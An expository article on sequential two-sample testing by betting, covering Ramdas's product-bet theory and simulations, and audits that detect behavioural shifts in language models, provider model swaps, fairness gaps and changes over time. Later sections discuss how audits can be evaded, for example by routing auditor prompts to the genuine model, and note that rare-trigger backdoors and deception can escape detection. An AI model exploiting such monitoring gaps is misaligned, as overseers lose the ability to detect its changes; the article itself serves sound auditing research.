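JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS(P, Q) is 0 if the distributions P and Q are equal and ln 2 if they do not overlap. Ramdas proved that no valid test can have a growth rate above 2 JS(P, Q) per pair.

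The proof uses the case of the null hypothesis in which both sources have distribution M. Let L_n be the likelihood of the first n pairs under P and Q, divided by their likelihood under M. Dividing by L_n converts averages under M into averages under P and Q, so the average of K_n/L_n under P and Q is at most the average of K_n under M, which is at most 1 for any valid test. Since the logarithm is concave, the average of ln K_n under P and Q is at most the average of ln L_n, which equals 2n JS(P, Q). Replacing M with any other common distribution R would weaken the bound by 2 KL(M‖R) per pair.

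The bet that reaches this limit multiplies the wealth by 4η(X)(1 − η(Y)), where η is again the estimated probability that a point came from P. This is the full-stake bet of Lhéritier and Cazals applied to one point from each source, 2η(X) times 2(1 − η(Y)). The labels are no longer random, however, so the bet needs a new proof of validity. Suppose that both points come independently from the same distribution, and let a be the average of η under it. The expected multiplier is then

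4a(1 − a) = 1 − (2a − 1)² ≤ 1.

The inequality holds for any η that the gambler chose from earlier data.

The product bet's growth rate is exactly 2 JS(P, Q) when η is the true probability η* = p/(p + q), where q is now the density of Q. Any other η lowers the growth rate by the classifier's excess cross-entropy loss per pair, so minimizing cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, maximizes the growth rate.

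Ramdas gives two learners that reach the limit without knowing P or Q. The simpler one divides the possible data values into cells. If a cell contains A points from P and B points from Q, the learner estimates η there as (A + 1)/(A + B + 2). The gambler splits the initial capital among finer and finer partitions, and the combined wealth eventually grows at the optimal rate for any P and Q. The other learner is a logistic classifier built from kernels. For small α, a test using either learner needs about ln(1/α)/(2 JS(P, Q)) pairs to reject, and no valid test needs fewer to first order.

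The two sources need not supply equal amounts of data. Ramdas compared two coins, one that lands heads 40% of the time and one that lands heads 60% of the time, and used 10,000 flips of one of them. Log wealth grew by 0.0395 per flip of that coin when the other was flipped equally often, and by 0.0786 when the other was flipped 64 times as often, close to the theoretical limit of 0.0811.

Ramdas's Stanford University homepage also lists a companion report, *Log-optimal independence testing by betting* (2026). The report develops the corresponding theory for independence. This theory is based on mutual information, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the joint distribution from the product of its marginals.

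### Product bets and additive bets

The kernel test and the deep two-sample test both use additive bets, which multiply wealth by 1 + λ(g(X) − g(Y)). This factor is at most 2, so log wealth grows by at most ln 2 per pair, compared with at most ln 4 for a product bet. Each type of bet reaches its limit when the two sources never overlap.

The difference is smaller when the sources overlap. For example, if X is 1 with probability 0.2 and Y is 1 with probability 0.8, the ideal η is 0.8 at 0 and 0.2 at 1.

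| Outcome | Probability | Product bet | Best additive bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, Y = 1 | 0.64 | × 2.56 | × 1.88 |
| X = Y | 0.32 | × 0.64 | × 1 |
| X = 1, Y = 0 | 0.04 | × 0.16 | × 0.12 |
| Growth rate per pair | | 0.3855 | 0.3192 |

The bets differ most when X and Y are equal. An additive bet neither wins nor loses on such a match. Two independent draws from the mixture M, here a fair coin, would match half the time, but these sources match in only 32% of pairs, so a match is evidence for the null hypothesis. The product bet therefore loses money on matches and in return wins more on the favourable outcome.

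This reasoning fails if X and Y depend on each other. Suppose each pair is (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal chance. X and Y never match, but they have the same distribution and are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A product bet with η(0) = 1 and η(1) = 0 multiplies the wealth by 4 for (0, 1) and by 0 for (1, 0), so the expected multiplier is 2. The first three pairs are all (0, 1) with probability 1/8, which brings the wealth to 64, so a test with α = 0.05 would raise a false alarm 12.5% of the time. An additive bet gains on one outcome exactly what it loses on the other, so it remains fair for these pairs, as it does for all exchangeable pairs.

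### Simulations with coins and normal distributions

Ramdas compared the tests in seven settings, with 400 runs per setting and up to 1,000 pairs per run. The table gives the mean number of pairs before rejection at α = 0.05, counting a run without a rejection as 1,000. The original kernel test stakes at most half the wealth. The full-range version can stake all of it and also estimates the witness function differently. Ramdas used ChatGPT to help with the derivations, code, experiments and manuscript.

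| Setting | Original kernel test | Full-range kernel test | Kernel product bet | Partition product bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, 0.4 and 0.6 | 150.1 | 133.3 | 159.3 | 123.4 |
| Coins, 0.2 and 0.8 | 23.3 | 19.8 | 17.2 | 12.3 |
| Normal, mean shift 0.5 | 147.8 | 111.6 | 130.3 | 128.9 |
| Normal, mean shift 1 | 52.8 | 40.8 | 37.7 | 30.7 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 and 1.5 | 169.8 | 129.7 | 142.5 | 244.9 |
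| Ten dimensions, one mean shifted by 0.5 | 325.0 | 238.8 | 214.4 | 181.6 |
| Four symbols | 53.6 | 43.0 | 40.1 | 28.7 |

Part of the improvement comes from larger stakes. For the coins with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the original test's caps on the stake and the witness function keep the multiplier at or below about 1.35. That allows a growth rate of about 0.176, and Ramdas measured 0.174. The full-range test reached 0.289 and the partition bet 0.382, close to the limit of 0.3855.

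A higher long-run growth rate doesn't guarantee an earlier rejection, because the gambler must first learn η. For the coins with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the kernel product bet took 159.3 pairs on average, compared with 150.1 for the original test. The partition bet did well when its cells suited the data, but it was the slowest test in the table for the change in standard deviation. When the sources were identical, no method falsely rejected in more than 47 of 1,000 runs.

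### Learning from images during the test

Ramdas also tested images, using 1,797 small scans of handwritten digits. He trained a neural network to recognise digits on 900 of them and drew the test data from the rest. In the hardest comparison, even digits made up half of the images from one source and three quarters from the other, and all images had heavy noise. The original kernel test on raw pixels rejected in 28% of runs and used an average of 976.6 pairs. A full-range kernel test on the network's internal features used an average of 248.7 pairs, and a product bet on the same features used 235.8. The difference between the last two was too small to separate them in 100 runs, so most of the improvement came from the features. In the other three comparisons, the product bet was clearly faster than the kernel test on the same features.

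The network can also keep learning during the test, as long as it scores each pair before training on it. Ramdas compared images of 3s and 8s, all turned by 90 degrees, a rotation the network had not seen in training. Retraining only a simple classifier on the network's fixed features gave a growth rate of 0.789, and fine-tuning the whole network raised it to 1.029. Fine-tuning barely sped up the rejection, which took 56.1 pairs instead of 56.8, because both versions waited 50 pairs before betting and then rejected almost at once.

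Fine-tuning was slower in a harder comparison, where one source was 70% 3s and the other 30%. It took 101.0 pairs, compared with 96.9 for fixed features, although its average wealth after 500 pairs was higher. A gambler who is unsure which version will do better can split the starting capital equally between them. The total is then always at least half of what the better version would have earned with all of the capital. In this comparison, the split test took 96.8 pairs.

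## Detecting changes in data and in model behaviour

A two-sample test can compare two versions of a language model by treating the replies of a reference version as one stream and those of the current version as the other. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) built an audit of this kind from the deep test of Pandeva and colleagues. They describe two possible users. One is a company that keeps fine-tuning its model and wants to know whether training for one task has changed its behaviour elsewhere. The other is a regulator that has certified a model, can reach it only through an API (an interface that accepts prompts and returns replies), and wants to know whether the model in service still behaves like the certified one.

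### Comparing a model with its earlier version

In each round, the auditor sends one prompt to both models. A behaviour score turns each reply into a number between 0 and 1, such as an estimate of how toxic it is. If the reference model's reply scores b and the current model's reply scores b′, the test multiplies the wealth by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′), where φ is a neural network trained on earlier rounds. The auditor doesn't need to see inside either model, but does need either continued access to the reference model or a store of its replies to prompts not yet used in the test.

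Richter and colleagues first looked for changes in toxicity. They took three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma) and fine-tuned them to remove their safety training, producing ten altered versions of each. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection, and an automatic classifier scored the replies. They tested each altered version 48 times, with up to 2,000 prompts per test and α = 0.05. Even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more, often only a few hundred. Results for the other two models were similar.

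To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds for the two streams. They ran 24 tests of 4,000 prompts per model, and the false alarm rate stayed below 5%, or at most one false alarm per model.

### How much change to accept

An exact test will eventually detect any difference in the scores, including one too small to matter. Richter and colleagues therefore let the auditor choose a tolerance ε. The null hypothesis becomes that the distance between the two score distributions is at most ε, where the distance is the largest gap in averages that any allowed network can produce. Each prompt now multiplies the wealth by

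(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε.

If the distance is at most ε, the numerator's expected value is at most 1 + ε, which is at most e^ε. The expected multiplier is then at most 1, so the usual limit on false alarms applies.

One way to choose the tolerance ε is to measure a change that the auditor considers harmless. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings, which control the randomness of its replies, produced a distance of 0.0038. A version that other developers had trained to refuse less was at a distance of 0.076. Richter and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity. At small tolerances, all 24 tests of each version detected the change, and detection became rarer as the tolerance approached the version's actual distance. The most toxic version was one trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, rather than the one trained to refuse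 less.

For one version, 3 of 24 tests raised an alarm at two tolerances that exceeded its estimated distance. If the false alarm rate were actually 5%, three or more alarms would occur about 12% of the time. The distance is also only an estimate, so this result doesn't contradict the guarantee.

Dividing by e^ε to allow for the tolerance lowers the log wealth by ε on every prompt, however small the bet. If a score is either 0 or 1 and averages 0.6 for the reference model and 0.4 for the current one, with independent replies, the distance is just under 0.2. The best network increases log wealth by about 0.039 per prompt before the division, so with ε = 0.05 the wealth shrinks even though the distance is nearly four times the tolerance. The proof that the test has power one excludes such cases by assuming that the network's log gain exceeds ε by a sufficient margin.

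### When both models receive the same prompt

Two models' replies to the same prompt are usually related, since a provocative prompt can draw toxic replies from both. The additive bet stays fair even when the scores of the two replies depend on each other.

The product bet 4η(b)(1 − η(b′)), which can reach the growth limit of 2 JS, requires independence, but only once the prompt is given. Suppose that both models have the same distribution of replies to a prompt x, and let a(x) be the average of η over those replies. If the models generate their replies independently, the expected multiplier for that prompt is

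4a(x)(1 − a(x)) ≤ 1.

This is the inequality Ramdas uses for independent pairs, applied to one prompt at a time. Since it holds for every prompt, it also holds on average over any mixture of prompts.

The null hypothesis here is that the models match on every prompt, which is stricter than matching in overall score distribution. Suppose half the prompts are about politics and half about medicine, and the reference model is toxic only on politics while the current model is toxic only on medicine. Their overall score distributions are identical, so an additive bet that uses only the scores cannot profit, but a network that also receives the prompt can detect the difference.

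### A fairness audit

Ramdas had already helped apply the two-sample game to decisions about people. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) compares two streams of one model's outputs, one for each of two groups, such as the people in each group who would repay a loan. The null hypothesis is that the average output is the same for both groups. Chugg, Ramdas and their co-authors want an audit to detect unfairness as early as possible, to avert harm to users and because collecting or labelling data can be expensive.

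Experiments on credit, census and insurance data compared the betting test with a permutation test repeated after each new batch of data. Without a correction for repeated testing, the permutation test occasionally rejected the null hypothesis sooner, but its false alarm rate was above 50%. The betting test kept its false alarm rate within the chosen limit.

Chugg and colleagues also allow a tolerance ε, but they subtract it inside the bet. Half of the starting capital goes to bets of the form 1 + λ(Y_0 − Y_1 − ε), where Y_0 and Y_1 are the outputs for the two groups, and the other half goes to bets in the opposite direction. The amount deducted for the tolerance is therefore proportional to the stake λ. In the example above, with averages of 0.6 and 0.4 and ε = 0.05, log wealth grows by about 0.022 per pair at the best stake, and the wealth reaches the threshold after about 164 pairs. Dividing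 by e^ε makes the wealth shrink in the same example.

The stake λ must not be negative in this version. If the two groups have equal averages, the payoff Y_0 − Y_1 − ε is negative on average, so a gambler with a negative stake would profit from a fair model. Chugg and colleagues print a range of stakes that includes negative values, and a program that used those values could raise false alarms.

### Checking which model answers

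A company that sells access to a model can replace it with a cheaper one without telling its customers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats detecting this as a two-sample problem in which the auditor has a full copy of the advertised model and can make a fixed number of queries. The replacement may be a compressed or fine-tuned version of that model, or a different model. A dishonest provider might also replace the model for only some queries, or recognise the auditor's prompts and send those to the genuine model. The test therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

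*SLICE* (2026) uses sequential evidence to audit a provider that answers an unknown share of queries with a cheaper model. The auditor repeatedly asks for random output. Language models are poor random number generators, and different models tend to give different answers. Across 28,000 replies per model and prompt, the most frequent reply from each of the two models was one the other almost never gave, so a single reply is strong evidence about which model produced it.

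Some methods detect changes without betting. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which several next tokens, the units of text that a model generates, are tied as the most likely. At the lowest randomness setting, the model's next token is always one of these. A token that only one version produces then indicates a change. This method needs few tokens to detect a change, but it doesn't measure how the model's behaviour differs.

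Another use is deciding whether to adopt an update when human labels are expensive. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), an automatic predictor estimates the label of every prompt, and people label only a sample. If m(X) is the predicted label for prompt X, Y is the human label, μ is the average prediction and r(X) is the chance of selecting X relative to uniform sampling, each human label gives the estimate

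Z = μ + (Y − m(X))/r(X).

Dividing by r(X) keeps the estimate correct on average, even though some prompts are more likely to be labelled than others. The gambler then multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(Z − δ), where λ ≥ 0, and profits if the average label is above the threshold δ.

### Finding out when a stream changed

The audits so far test whether two sources differ. Someone monitoring a single stream usually wants to know when it changed, and an ordinary betting test can be slow to react because the gambler may lose money before the change.

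Suppose that the coin from the first section is fair for 500 flips and then starts landing heads with probability 3/5. A gambler who always stakes 1/5 changes their log wealth by an average of

½ ln 1.2 + ½ ln 0.8 ≈ −0.0204

per fair flip, and so loses about 10.2 over the 500 flips. After the change, they must recover that loss and earn another 3.0 to reach a wealth of 20. At 0.0201 per flip, this takes about 656 flips, compared with 149 if the coin had been biased from the start. If the change came after 5,000 flips, the delay would be about 5,200.

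A gambler who adapts the stake loses less, because the stake settles near zero while the coin is fair. However, the fair flips still influence the stake after the change. For the fairness audit, Chugg and colleagues proved that if a gap of at least Δ opens at round n, the expected rejection time is at most of the order n + ln(1/(αΔ²))/Δ². An unspecified constant multiplies the whole expression, including n, so the bound doesn't rule out a delay between the change and rejection that grows with n.

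Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, restart the bet at every time. Imagine that a new gambler enters before each round with one unit of money, and let M_n be the combined wealth of all the gamblers after round n. If they all bet the same way and L_n is the multiplier in round n, then

M_n = L_n(M_{n−1} + 1), with M_0 = 0.

A gambler who enters just after the change has no earlier losses to recover. If there is no change, each gambler's expected wealth is at most 1, so the combined wealth after n rounds is at most n on average. More generally, the expected combined wealth at any stopping time τ is at most the expected value of τ. Let the alarm sound when M_n reaches 1/α. Then

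1/α ≤ E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ],

so the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α rounds.

An e-detector's guarantee is weaker than that of a betting test, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. An e-detector may be certain to raise one eventually. With α = 0.05, it guarantees an average of only 20 rounds before a false alarm, so users need a much smaller α.

A second version, named CUSUM after a classical method, follows only the richest gambler:

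M_n = L_n · max(M_{n−1}, 1).

For the coin, a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 flips before a false alarm. After the change, the alarm takes at most about 350 flips on average, whether the change came after 500 flips or 50,000, because the leading gambler never starts a round with less than 1.

Shin and colleagues tried the method on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They set α = 0.001, so that false alarms would be more than ten regular seasons apart on average. They assumed that the average margin was at most −1 before the change, and looked for a rise above +1. Their only other assumption was that no margin exceeded 80 points. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. More recently, *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*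 (2026) also used betting to detect changes in streams of unstructured data.

### Very small differences

Betting tests can miss small differences that a fixed-sample test would often detect. Ramdas studied two coins whose chances of landing heads differ by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of flips of each coin. The chances are about 43% and 57% with 100 flips of each coin, and about 49% and 51% with 6,400. He simulated 8,000 data sets for each sample size and checked the bettor's wealth only at the end.

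| Flips of each coin | Betting test rejects | Exact permutation test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8% | 48.5% |
| 400 | 1.8% | 49.7% |
| 1,600 | 0.8% | 50.4% |
| 6,400 | 0.3% | 51.6% |

The gambler has to learn the coins' probabilities, which reduces log wealth by about ln N in total over N flips. The gap between the probabilities shrinks just fast enough that the evidence in the data does not grow with N, so this loss eventually outweighs the evidence. Ramdas proved that the same happens with any finite number of possible outcomes. The test still has power one against a fixed difference, because the evidence then grows in proportion to N. The permutation test is valid for only one look at the data.

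Some statisticians argue that an analyst who can set a maximum sample size need not accept this loss. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, start with a conventional test of N observations. After each observation, they compute the probability, under the null hypothesis, that this test will reject at the end. This probability is a martingale that starts at α and ends at 1 if the test rejects or 0 if it doesn't. In one example with 100 observations, the conventional test has 91% power. A sequential likelihood-ratio test has 79% power if it uses the true alternative and 47% if it has to learn the alternative from the data.

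However, Koning and van Meer's version rejects early only if the remaining data cannot change the outcome. In their example, the probability of rejection is above 0.999 after 77 observations, but the test has still not rejected. An analyst who stops there can use that probability as the significance level of a further test.

Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, reject as soon as the predicted probability that the final test will reject crosses a threshold. If the final test has level 0.0475 and the threshold is 0.95, the overall type I error is at most 0.0475/0.95 = 0.05. They use simulation to find a less conservative threshold. In one example, power was 0.90 for the fixed-sample test, 0.91 for their test and 0.44 for an e-process. The two sequential tests had a slightly larger maximum sample. Their test typically saved about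 a quarter of the observations when the null hypothesis was false.

Both methods need a planned maximum sample size, which a regulator monitoring an API indefinitely doesn't have. They also need to calculate or simulate what would happen under the null hypothesis. This is harder when the two sources may share any distribution. Koning and van Meer acknowledge that it isn't always clear how to extend their construction to large families of distributions. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) keeps the betting framework but adapts the bets to a deadline.

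### Interpreting an alarm

A rejection is evidence of a difference, which may be an improvement. In another experiment, Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model that translates better. Average scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, were 0.168 for Llama 3 and 0.297 for Aya. The audit detected the difference in nearly all of the 32 runs after 100 samples.

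An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a change may come from the users' prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools or the rules for refusing requests. Sending the same prompts to both models rules out a change in the prompts, but the scoring method can still change. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines systems in which a second language model judges the replies, and tests separately whether that judge has changed. A common method, which repeats an uncorrected test after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. The betting method kept false alarms within its limit and detected the changes in the judge if it had enough check items.

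Two models may behave differently even if the test raises no alarm. The audit of the least altered versions of Llama 3 missed about a fifth of the changes after 2,000 prompts. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test is not designed to find backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, there is an 82% chance that 2,000 random prompts will contain none. A toxicity score also can't reveal a change in honesty, and there may be no reliable score for behaviours such as deception.

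To show that an update is acceptable, an auditor can instead make "the update is worse by more than a set margin" the null hypothesis and bet against it. A rejection is evidence that any loss of quality is within the margin, but only for the prompts and scores in the test. Chugg and colleagues similarly warn that a poorly designed fairness audit may certify a system as fair while hiding problems that are harder to check, such as where its data came from.
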